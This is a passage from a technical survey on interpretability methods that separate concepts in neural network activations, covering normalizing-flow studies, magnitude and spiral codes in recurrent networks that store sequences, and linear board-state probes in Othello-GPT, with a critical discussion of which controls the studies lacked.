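$$\tfrac12\|\beta\|^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{k\neq F}\|\beta'_k\|^2 + \frac{\|\beta'_F - \sigma\beta_F\|^2}{2(1-\sigma^2)} - \log|\det J_T(\alpha)| - \log|\det J_T(\alpha')|.$$

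The published version omits the factors of ½, which only changes the scale of the blocks. The determinants stop $T$ from shrinking all the blocks to zero, and the fraction determines which concepts go in which block. Suppose $\sigma = 0.9$ and block $F$ has a single coordinate, whose value for the first picture is 1. The fraction is 0 if the second picture's value is 0.9 and about 8.5 if it is −0.9, whereas in any other block either value would add about 0.4. The loss is therefore lowest when block $F$ contains what the two pictures share and nothing that differs between them.

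The residual block is less well determined, because no pairs share a residual. Suppose $T$ separates digit, colour and residual perfectly, and replace $\beta_0$ with $R(\beta_1)\beta_0$, where $R$ is a rotation that depends on the digit block. A rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes, so the loss is the same for every pair. But the new residual block mixes the digit with the style of writing, so swapping the digit block now changes the style too. Rotating the colour block in this way would raise the loss, since two pictures with the same colour and different digits would no longer match. The loss therefore penalizes this kind of mixing in the named concepts but not in the residual, which has the same freedom as the Gaussian sources discussed earlier. If a swap leaves the rest of the picture intact, this is because training happened to find a suitable map.

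### Choosing the block sizes

Before training, one has to decide how many coordinates each block gets. Esser and colleagues estimate this from the same pairs. For each unit they compute the correlation between its activations for the two pictures, and then add up the correlations over all $N$ units to get a score $s_F$. The residual gets the highest possible score, $s_0 = N$. Block $F$ then receives

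$$N_F = \left\lfloor N\,\frac{e^{s_F}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \right\rfloor$$

coordinates, and the residual gets whatever remains. If a layer ignores a concept, pictures that share it should have no more similar activations than other pictures, and the block should be small.

They tried this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours, with two networks that each had a 64-unit layer:

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
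|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The classifier's task does not depend on colour, and its colour block is the smaller one. However, the printed formula is very unlikely to have produced these sizes, because with $N = 64$ a block of 11 or 12 coordinates would require an average correlation above 0.98. If one divides the scores by $N$ first, the sizes correspond to much more plausible averages: close to 0 for digit and about 0.5 for colour in the autoencoder, and about 0.7 for digit and close to 0 for colour in the classifier.

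On that reading, a concept with no measurable correlation still receives 11 or 12 of the 64 coordinates, so the sizes rank the concepts but don't measure how much of the layer each one occupies. The method is designed for nonlinear codes, but the correlation score it starts with can miss them, because it is calculated for one unit at a time and detects a concept only if the concept shifts a unit's average activation. For example, the autoencoder's code must contain the digit to reconstruct the picture, yet the average correlation for digit is near zero.

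### What swapping a block changes

In the ColorMNIST autoencoder, replacing the digit block changed which digit the decoder drew, and replacing the colour block changed its colours. Esser and colleagues also used two blocks for an autoencoder of animal faces, one for the kind of animal and a residual for everything else. When they swapped the animal block, the decoder drew the new animal looking in the same direction as the old one. On fashion photographs, they transferred clothing between people in different poses, so the method doesn't depend on closely aligned pictures. The evidence for all three results is a selection of example pictures, with no count of how often swaps succeeded.

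They also edited the digit classifier's activations. The classifier was about 97% accurate. They moved one block in small random steps, mapped each step back to activations, and recorded the classifier's output. Moving the digit block changed the predicted class, and moving the colour block hardly affected it. They conclude that the classifier is almost invariant to colour.

This result is almost guaranteed once $T$ works. An accurate classifier's prediction is nearly a function of the digit, so it must change when the activations are changed to correspond to another digit, and stay the same when only the colour changes. The experiment therefore confirms that $T$ found the digit, but it doesn't show whether the layer discarded the colour, because the result would be the same if the layer retained the colour perfectly and the classifier's last step ignored it.

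A third experiment shows that the method needs little labelling. To define "roundness", a user draws one sketch with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws every training picture in both styles to produce pairs that differ in roundness. Esser and colleagues fitted a flow with blocks for roundness and greyscale to a 2,048-unit layer of ResNet-50, and found that the classifier responded to roundness but not to greyscale.

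### The unsupervised version

Without any pairs, one can still train the flow in the usual way, so that the activations become standard normal. Sampling from a normal distribution, applying $T^{-1}$ and decoding then turns an ordinary autoencoder into an image generator. Esser and colleagues scored the pictures by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image classifier represents them. Lower is better. They compared their generator with five others:

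| Data set | Flow on an autoencoder | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 | 30.3 |

These scores show that the flow has learned where the activations lie, but as with the two Gaussian sources, this doesn't mean its coordinates are factors. Esser and colleagues leave users to assign meanings to the coordinates after training.

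Moving in a straight line between two pictures in the flow's coordinates gave clean intermediate pictures, while a straight line in the autoencoder's own code gave ghostly double images. This comparison also doesn't show that the flow separates factors, because a flow that follows the distribution of the activations keeps the intermediate points in regions the decoder can handle either way.

To find the direction for an attribute in the unsupervised coordinates, they took the average difference between faces with and without it. Moving along the direction for beards also changed the person's apparent gender in three of the four examples. They explained this by the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

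### Recovering what a classifier discards

No map on a classifier's layer can show what the layer has lost. Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs*, a companion study from 2020, therefore bring in an autoencoder whose code $c$ retains nearly everything in the picture. They fit a flow $t$ to this code whose coupling functions also receive the classifier's activations $\alpha$:

$$v = t(c \mid \alpha), \qquad c = t^{-1}(v \mid \alpha).$$

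Training makes $v$ standard normal for every value of $\alpha$, so $v$ should contain the information in the picture that is missing from the layer. To see what the layer ignores, one keeps $\alpha$ fixed, decodes several random draws of $v$, and looks at what varies between the resulting pictures. A second flow, trained on pairs as before, divides the code into blocks for concepts, so that one can examine how much of each concept the layer retains. Since this flow acts on the autoencoder's code, clean blocks are not evidence that the classifier's own layer is factorized.

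Rombach and colleagues followed SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, as it learned to recognize ColorMNIST digits. At 20 points during training, they held $v$ fixed, let $\alpha$ vary over validation pictures, and measured what share of each concept block's variance this produced. The supplement to *Making Sense of CNNs* gives two of the points in figures:

| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
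|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

The change came between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. They also tested the network before any training, and its layer accounted mostly for background colour and less for the colour of the digit. So the measure distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. The untrained layer may still contain the digit, because random layers made digits easier to read out in Alain and Bengio's experiment. The low share may only mean that $t$ failed to extract the digit from $\alpha$.

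They then applied the method to FaceNet, which turns pictures of faces into vectors so that pictures of the same person lie close together. For each of 100 faces, they drew 250 values of $v$. The variation among the decoded pictures grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the layer, so most of the information loss happens in the later layers. Glasses stayed visible at every depth, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

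To check this, they swapped one concept block at a time in the autoencoder's code and measured how far FaceNet's vector moved. The average distance was 1.06 for gender, 1.00 for glasses, and between 0.80 and 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smiling. All six distances include the autoencoder's error in redrawing the face. Without the distance for a face redrawn with no edits, only the differences between concepts are informative, and these support the conclusion about glasses moderately well.

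The conditional flow also helps show what an adversarial attack does to a network. Such an attack changes a picture almost invisibly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Rombach and colleagues computed $v$ from the original picture of a Siamese cat, combined it with the activations for the attacked picture, and decoded the result. The picture decoded from early layers of ResNet-101 still showed the cat, but in late layers it moved towards a mountain lion, the class the network predicted. $v$'s share of the code's variance rose from 7% at a convolutional layer to 85% at the network's final scores. They infer that the more information a layer discards, the more easily an attack can change its activations.

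Rombach and colleagues swapped the blocks for correlated attributes. Swapping the gender block of a face also changed hair length, and swapping the beard block had no effect on women's faces. They see this as a strength, because the model appears to have learned that gender influences beards and not the other way round. But if beard and gender are supposed to be separate factors, the beard block has failed to control the beard. CelebA has hardly any women with beards, so training doesn't determine the map for this combination.

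### StyleFlow and fixed editing directions

Image generators are convenient for fitting a flow because they generate each image from a short code. StyleGAN, a leading face generator in 2020, first turns 512 random numbers into a code $w$ of the same length and then generates a face from $w$. People usually edited a face by moving $w$ in a fixed direction, such as the one from neutral to smiling faces.

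Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, replaced the fixed direction with a flow. They generated 10,000 faces and used existing classifiers to assign each one 17 attribute values, eight for properties such as age, pose and glasses and nine for lighting. They then trained a flow to produce codes from standard normal noise $u$ and the attributes $a$:

$$w = \Phi(u, a).$$

They used a continuous flow instead of coupling layers. It transforms $u$ by solving a differential equation whose right-hand side is a trained network, and solving the equation backwards gives the inverse. To change a face's attributes from $a$ to $a'$, one recovers $u = \Phi^{-1}(w, a)$ and then computes $\Phi(u, a')$.

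$\Phi$ takes the attributes as inputs, so it has no blocks for them and isn't a separating map under the general definition. The noise $u$ corresponds to the residual and has the same freedom. Replacing $u$ with $R(a)u$, where $R$ is a rotation that depends on the attributes, leaves the likelihood of every code unchanged but changes what an edit does. The training objective therefore doesn't require the edited face to belong to the same person.

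In practice it usually did. Abdal and colleagues edited pose, lighting and expression one after another, and used a face-recognition program to judge whether the person was still the same:

| Method | FID | Judged the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Image2StyleGAN (differences between paired codes) | 82.49 | 0% |
| InterFaceGAN (directions from linear classifiers) | 67.08 | 30% |
| GANSpace (directions from PCA) | 64.69 | 55% |
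| StyleFlow | 53.15 | 95% |

Some of this advantage is unrelated to curved maps. StyleFlow applies each edit only to selected layers of the generator, as GANSpace does. Without this selection, StyleFlow's share drops to 90%. GANSpace uses no labels, while StyleFlow learns from all 17 attribute values at once, which worked better than training on one at a time. For expression alone, GANSpace preserved identity slightly better than StyleFlow.

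Abdal and colleagues also found that the same edit moved different faces in directions up to 36° apart. When they replaced the curved path of an edit with a straight line, the results were still better than those of every competing method, so the advantage came mainly from letting the direction depend on the face.

A matrix can do that as well. If an invertible matrix $U$ separates the factors, replacing the block $\beta_j$ with $\beta_j^*$ moves the code by $U^{-1}$ applied to the difference $\beta_j^* - \beta_j$ (with zeros for all other blocks). When the block has several coordinates, the direction of this movement depends on the starting face. The comparison shows that StyleFlow beats fixed directions, but leaves open whether StyleFlow would beat a matrix with blocks.

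### PluGeN and unusual combinations

*PluGeN* (Wołczyk, Proszewska and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the general definition. Its flow, a NICE network with four coupling layers, gives each attribute a single coordinate. The training loss pulls this coordinate towards 1 for faces that have the attribute and towards −1 for faces that don't. The remaining coordinates form a residual with a standard normal distribution. A face is edited by changing an attribute's coordinate and inverting the flow. Unlike StyleFlow, PluGeN does this without first determining the face's other attributes.

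Wołczyk and colleagues wanted to produce combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as women with beards, whereas Rombach and colleagues had accepted the correlation. On StyleGAN, 90% of PluGeN's edits produced the requested attribute, compared with 86% for StyleFlow. The largest gain was in adding glasses, where PluGeN succeeded 90% of the time and StyleFlow 70%. The same commercial program labelled the training faces and judged the edits, so edits that reproduce its systematic errors count as successes. StyleFlow had the better FID, 32.59 against 46.51. Wołczyk and colleagues argue that FID penalizes unusual combinations because real pictures rarely contain them.

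A second experiment brought in a linear method. The network was a variational autoencoder, a type that training encourages to have approximately normal codes. The competitor, MSP, uses a projection matrix to separate attributes from everything else. For 20 combinations of two attributes on CelebA, another classifier judged how often the edited face had both:

| Requested combination | PluGeN | MSP | Conditional flow |
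|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with beard | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Man with make-up | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Man without make-up | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The conditional flow works like StyleFlow, with attributes as inputs. PluGeN was much better at adding beards to images of women, but MSP's matrix did just as well on average. MSP trains its matrix together with the autoencoder, so the code can adapt until a matrix is enough to separate the attributes, whereas PluGeN is fitted to a finished code. The equal averages therefore show that a network can be trained to have linearly separable attributes with little loss in performance, but not that a matrix would have separated the attributes in the finished code.

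PluGeN had more difficulty with unusual combinations of attributes. Wołczyk and colleagues generated new faces with requested attributes and scored them by F1, which combines missed and false detections into one number with a maximum of 1. PluGeN scored 0.69 on combinations taken from the CelebA test set. When they chose each attribute independently, its score fell to 0.44, still above the best competitor's 0.39. Some of the independently chosen combinations were contradictory, such as bald people with blond hair, and the classifier that judged the faces was trained on correlated attributes.

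They also varied how strongly training pushed the autoencoder's codes towards a normal distribution. At half the usual strength, F1 dropped from 0.66 to 0.45. They conclude that a flow cannot disentangle factors in a code that isn't already partly structured. Taken literally, this conflicts with the existence theorems, which require a smooth embedding but not a partly structured one. More likely, a suitable map exists but training didn't find it, even though they tried flows of three sizes and kept the best. *PluGeN* is one of several such add-ons. *Flow Plugin Network for conditional generation* (2021) likewise places a flow on the code of a trained autoencoder and supplies the attributes as inputs.

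### Missing controls

None of these studies fitted an invertible matrix to the same layer with the same labels and block sizes. That comparison would show whether separating the layer's factors requires a nonlinear map.

| Study | Closest linear comparison | Untrained network | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and colleagues | Straight lines in the autoencoder's code | No | No |
| Rombach and colleagues | None | Yes, SqueezeNet before training | No |
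| Abdal and colleagues | Fixed directions | No | No |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | A matrix trained with the autoencoder | No | Rare combinations, not systematically withheld |

A matrix might have worked well on StyleGAN in particular, because StyleGAN's first stage is a trained network that can make the code more linear before the flow receives it. Abdal and colleagues describe a linear code as a useful simplification that gives good results.

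It would have been easy to hold out combinations in ColorMNIST, where digit and colour vary independently. One could train $T$ without any red 7s, then replace the colour block of a blue 7 with that of a red 3 and check whether the decoder produces a red 7. Success on new images of familiar combinations is weaker evidence, because it doesn't test how $T$ behaves on combinations missing from its training data.

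### After 2021

Flows have also been fitted to trained text networks. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) fits one to the code of Optimus, a text autoencoder, and compares training with and without labels. Classifiers distinguished sentences about food, oxygen, the sun and water more accurately when they were given the output of the flow trained with labels than when they were given the output of the unsupervised flow or the original code. This agrees with the theory, since the flow can learn which sentences belong together only from labels.

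Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, have largely replaced StyleGAN. Fitting a flow to them is harder because their activations change from step to step. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) studies one of them, FLUX.1, with a mostly linear method that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. FLUX.1's activations grow by about an order of magnitude over the steps, and its normalization layers depend on both the step and the prompt, so a flow fitted at one step would probably not work at another. A flow could instead take the step as an additional input, as StyleFlow's map does with the attributes.

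## Recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

The flow studies never tried an invertible matrix on the layers they examined. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) treated the token at each position of a sequence as a factor and first looked for linear blocks. They found none in their smallest networks, and then tested one specific nonlinear code.

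### The task and the networks

The network reads a sequence of one to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, followed by a marker, and then has to output the same tokens in the same order. It is a recurrent network, so it reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single vector, the hidden state $h$. The type used here is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). At each step it computes a candidate $u_t$ from the current token and the previous state, and mixes the candidate into the state:

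$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

The gate $z_t$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each unit. While the network produces its output, it receives each token it produces as its next input, and this feedback is essential.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million sequences. On average over five runs, the 48-unit networks repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all. The state at the end of the input must therefore contain nearly every token and its position, so this is the layer to test.

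### Looking for linear blocks

They first hypothesized that the GRU gives each position its own linear subspace. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, leaving the GRU unchanged. This is a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding linear blocks through interchange interventions. They then copied the blocks for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. An edit counted as successful only if the network then output the whole expected sequence.

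The second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it could find the pair that begins with the last token and output that pair's second token. Changing one token would then mean replacing two blocks.

The last column gives results for the magnitude-based edit described further on:

| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
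|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Networks with 512 or more units have a separate subspace for each position, and those with 256 units have subspaces for pairs. The study's introduction also lists the 128-unit networks as having position subspaces, but the 1% in the table contradicts this, and even pair subspaces work only about half the time at that size. At 48 and 64 units, both hypotheses fail completely.

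The search method might have missed linear blocks that were there, so Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that received no feedback during output. At 64 units these networks solved the task perfectly and pair edits succeeded 95% of the time, so the method can find linear blocks in a state of this size. This control also shows that lack of space isn't the whole reason for a nonlinear code. The researchers point out that a linear code needs roughly 300 distinguishable directions, one for each token at each position, while a magnitude code needs only 30, but 64 units were enough for linear blocks without feedback.

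### From closing gates to magnitudes

A third hypothesis came from how the gates behave. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units close sharply at different positions, so each unit freezes once its position has passed. In the 64-unit network, all gates close gradually and together, and each new token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

A single unit shows how this works. Let the inputs be three signs $s_1, s_2, s_3$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that the candidate is just the current sign. With gate values 1, 1/4 and 1/13, the first sign enters at full strength and then shrinks by 3/4 and by 12/13, which leaves it with weight 9/13. The second ends up with $1/4 \times 12/13 = 3/13$ and the third with 1/13. Apart from a common factor of 9/13, the state is

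$$h = s_1 + \frac{s_2}{3} + \frac{s_3}{9}.$$

Csordás and colleagues call such codes onion representations, because one has to peel off the outer layers to get at the inner ones.

### Three signs in one number

If the three signs are independent and both values are equally likely, the variance of $h$ is $1 + 1/9 + 1/81 = 91/81$. The best linear probe for each sign has an $R^2$ equal to that sign's share of the variance, which is 81/91 (about 0.89) for $s_1$, 9/91 (about 0.10) for $s_2$ and 1/91 (about 0.01) for $s_3$. Judging by the probes, $h$ contains hardly any information about the third sign.

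In fact it determines all three. The second and third terms add up to at most 4/9 in size, so they can never outweigh the first, and the sign of $h$ is $s_1$. Subtract $s_1$, and the sign of the remainder is $s_2$. Subtract $s_2/3$, and what is left is $s_3/9$. For $h = 5/9$ the steps are:

1. $5/9$ is positive, so $s_1 = +1$, and the remainder is $-4/9$.
2. $-4/9$ is negative, so $s_2 = -1$, and the remainder is $-1/9$.
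3. $-1/9$ is negative, so $s_3 = -1$.

With more signs, this method works as long as each term is less than half the size of the previous one, because the later terms together are then smaller than the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this kind for the repeat task, with a fixed ratio of 0.4. It learned only its token vectors and output layer, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

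Although $h$ determines the signs, it isn't factorized. The general definition assigns each coordinate to one factor, and here there is only one coordinate. If $T(h)$ depends on $s_1$ alone, it takes at most two values. But $h$ takes eight, so $T$ cannot be invertible. This holds even if $T$ is discontinuous.

Two spare units that always output 0 solve the problem. Choose smooth functions $f_2$ and $f_3$ that give the correct $s_2$ and $s_3$ at the eight possible values of $h$. Two coupling steps then separate the signs:

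$$(h, 0, 0) \;\to\; (h,\, f_2(h),\, f_3(h)) = (h, s_2, s_3) \;\to\; \Big(h - \frac{s_2}{3} - \frac{s_3}{9},\; s_2,\; s_3\Big) = (s_1, s_2, s_3).$$

For $h = 5/9$, the first step gives $(5/9, -1, -1)$ and the second gives $(1, -1, -1)$. No matrix can do this, because every linear combination of the three units is a multiple of $h$. Each sign needs its own coordinate, so one spare unit would not be enough.

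The functions $f_2$ and $f_3$ are more complicated than they look. As $h$ runs through its eight values from lowest to highest, $s_1$ changes once, $s_2$ three times and $s_3$ seven times. The $n$th sign changes $2^n - 1$ times, so a probe that computes a ninth sign directly from $h$ needs a function that changes value 511 times. A probe that recovers the signs one at a time needs only a threshold and a subtraction at each step.

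Csordás and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained probes to read the entire sequence from the final state of the 64-unit GRUs:

| Probe | Sequences read correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1% |
| Multilayer network | 4% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% |
| Peeling probe | 97% |

The peeling probe identifies the largest token, subtracts its vector at the appropriate scale, and repeats. Feedback lets a GRU do much the same thing, since it can use the token it has just produced to determine what to remove. A low score from a flexible probe, such as the multilayer network's 4%, may mean only that training didn't find the function, even when all the information is present.

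### Editing one token

To test whether the network uses magnitudes, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token $i$ at position $j$ by another token $i'$, using the formula

$$h' = h + (g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b)\odot(e_{i'} - e_i).$$

Each token has a trained vector $e$, the same at every position. The expression in front of $e$ scales it for position $j$, separately for each unit, using four trained vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The exponential term represents the hypothesis, and the other two terms allow some deviation from it.

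These edits succeeded 83% of the time at 48 units and 87% at 64, while the subspace edits succeeded at most 1% of the time at those sizes. The gap isn't explained by the greater difficulty of the position edits, which replaced about half of the tokens at once instead of one. The pair edits also changed a single token, and Csordás and colleagues show that the pair edits would have succeeded if position subspaces existed.

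The edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention in nonlinear coordinates. Peeling a state gives one vector per token and a remainder, and adding the scaled vectors back to the remainder restores the state. Swapping the vector at position $j$ changes the state exactly as the formula does. For nine tokens and 64 units, the coordinates are ten vectors of 64 numbers each, so the map provides the extra dimensions that were required for the three signs. The map meets the general definition only approximately, because the probe sometimes misreads a token and the remainder may depend on several tokens.

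The study presents these networks as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among six such counterexamples, alongside work on language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle can still lie in its own plane, which a matrix can isolate. The magnitude code is a more serious exception because all positions share the same directions.

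### The value of a form chosen in advance

A network that repeats nine-token sequences correctly has a different state for each sequence, so an invertible map that separates the tokens is guaranteed to exist for both the 64-unit and the 1,024-unit networks. The magnitude edit is better evidence because it could easily have failed.

Under the formula, replacing one token with another at position 2 must shift the state by the same vector whatever the other eight tokens are. A flexible map could let the shift depend on the other tokens in any way that fits the data. There are about $2 \times 10^{13}$ sequences of nine tokens and a million in the training set, so memorizing individual cases would not help on new ones.

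The formula also has few parameters. With 64 units, it has 2,176, of which $30 \times 64$ are for the token vectors and $4 \times 64$ are for the scales. A separate vector for each token at each position would require 17,280. The rotation in the subspace test has 2,016 degrees of freedom, and the assignment of coordinates to positions adds more, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain why the linear hypothesis failed.

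Success also depends on what the unmodified network does with the edited state. The small number of parameters matters so much here because the flexible alignment maps discussed later can pass a similar test even on untrained networks. Csordás and colleagues didn't try their edit on an untrained network, but they tried it on the 64-unit networks without feedback, which use linear blocks, and it worked only 41% of the time.

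The form was chosen "in advance" only in the sense that the researchers fixed it before they fitted the edits. That counts against overfitting, but they chose the form after two other hypotheses had failed and after looking at the gates of the same networks.

More seriously, the edit also works 94% to 95% of the time on the largest networks, which have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think that units with different decay rates can together imitate gates that close one after another. If so, a successful edit alone doesn't show that a network uses a magnitude code. The case that the small networks use one depends on magnitude edits succeeding where subspace edits and linear probes both fail.

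Their other control, which fixes $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, is rather weak evidence that the exponential is necessary. Accuracy fell to 21%, but fixing these values also forces the scale of every unit to grow by the same amount at each position, so the drop may come from the fixed slope rather than the missing exponential.

### A test on English words

A partial replication from October 2026 is relevant to that doubt. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a network that repeats English words phoneme by phoneme. The network is an LSTM, an older relative of the GRU that has two state vectors, here with 128 units each. Yair Lakretz, one of the researchers, had trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words with other colleagues for an earlier study.

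Each phoneme changed the network's state less the later it came in a word. In three untrained networks of the same design, the size of the change stayed the same across positions, so training produced the decay. The direction of the change also varied with position, whereas a pure magnitude code would keep it fixed. The changes caused by the same phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones.

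They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and also turns by a fixed angle at each step. The angle differs between pairs of coordinates. They tested it with single-phoneme edits:

| Edit | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Magnitude (the formula above) | 0.631 | 0.901 |
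| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral uses 896 parameters for position and the magnitude formula uses 1,024, so the spiral's advantage doesn't come from extra flexibility. The advantage is largest late in a word, where the magnitude edit's accuracy drops sharply because the scales have become too similar to tell positions apart.

A formula with a straight line in place of the exponential, and a free slope for each unit, reached 0.658, about the same as the full magnitude formula (0.650 in that comparison), so the exponential isn't needed in this network. A fixed vector multiplied by one number per position, the purest form of magnitude coding, reached 0.635. Freely choosing the scales for each position raised this to 0.773. Magnitude alone thus accounts for most of the successful edits, and the turning accounts for much of the rest.

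The decoder's knowledge of English makes these results harder to interpret, because the network may complete a familiar word even when an edit only roughly hits its target. When both the original and the edited sequence were real words, the magnitude and spiral edits succeeded more than 99% of the time, and even the position subspace edits succeeded 56.8% of the time. Momeni and colleagues studied a single trained network, so networks of other sizes may behave differently. They suggest testing whether the angle between positions grows towards 90° in larger networks. If it does, the magnitude code and the separate subspaces would be two ends of one range.

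### Other recurrent networks

Similar shapes arise in theoretical work on small recurrent networks. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* analyses networks that must recall inputs after a delay, starting with linear recurrences. A linear recurrence multiplies its state by the same matrix $W$ at every step, so an input that entered along direction $w$ points along $W^s w$ after $s$ steps. If $W$ both shrinks and rotates the state, the stored inputs lie on a spiral with the oldest input smallest, which suits a network that has to read the sequence backwards. The GRUs instead need the first token to be largest, which their closing gates achieve. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports from the same work that when more features compete for the state, nonlinear networks with two units tend either to keep a feature for every delay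 the task requires or to drop it entirely.

Peeling gives access to the tokens in one fixed order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which makes the code unsuitable for tasks that need stored items in an arbitrary order. The networks in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) instead keep items from different times in separate subspaces. They perform the N-back task, which requires comparing each new item with the one $N$ steps earlier.

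State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, are the obvious next place to look for magnitude codes, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with these models in mind. The evidence so far is indirect. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025), a model with too little capacity for its task remembered the earliest items best. A code that stores early items at the largest scale would produce this pattern, but so could a code that gives them larger subspaces. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of learned directions, and reports that Mamba and the transformer Pythia have almost identical features in their middle layers. If a token occurs at two positions in a magnitude code, its direction appears once with a larger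 coefficient, so this method would not reveal the token's positions.

### A decaying sum in a transformer

A transformer has less need for such a code, because its attention layers can read earlier positions directly instead of relying on a single state to store them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict sequences made up of three symbols, generated by a random process with three hidden states. They still found a sum of the same form. After the attention layer, the activations contain a sum of one vector per earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. The researchers derived the rate of decay from the random process. In the transformer they examined most closely, the weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back.

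This is above the limit of 1/2, so one can't reliably peel the sum. The newest token has weight 1, while the three before it have weights of about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, which add up to slightly more than 1. Three identical older tokens can therefore outweigh a different new one. The transformer's task doesn't require it to avoid this, because it has to estimate the current hidden state, not repeat the sequence.

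## The Othello network and the choice of factors

Csordás and colleagues kept their factors fixed, one token per position, and looked for a map that separated them. Researchers studying a transformer trained on the board game Othello made more progress by keeping the probe linear and changing the factors.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour, and every move must flip at least one. A single move can therefore change squares far away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

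### Reading the board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 activations per move to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they left one of the four possible openings out of the training games and tested on all four, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorized the games.

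They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. These are the error rates at the best layer for each probe:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. Training the network changed the linear probe's error rate little but removed nearly all of the nonlinear probe's errors.

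*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the worry that a flexible probe in this experiment might work out the board from the moves by itself. The probe is unlikely to have worked out the flips, because the same kind of probe did hardly better than a linear one on the untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. The probe could still have performed some simpler computation on the trained network's activations.

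To test whether the network uses the board state to predict moves, Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the network represents the board and that this representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

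### Whose disc it is

The change of factors came from looking at single neurons. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron in the same network that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. In both cases, the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player to move has one on E2. The neuron also responded to an empty C0, the next square on that diagonal (the letters stand for rows, and Nanda numbers the columns from 0). Together, these conditions make C0 a legal move.

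In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. On the original labels of black, white or empty, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

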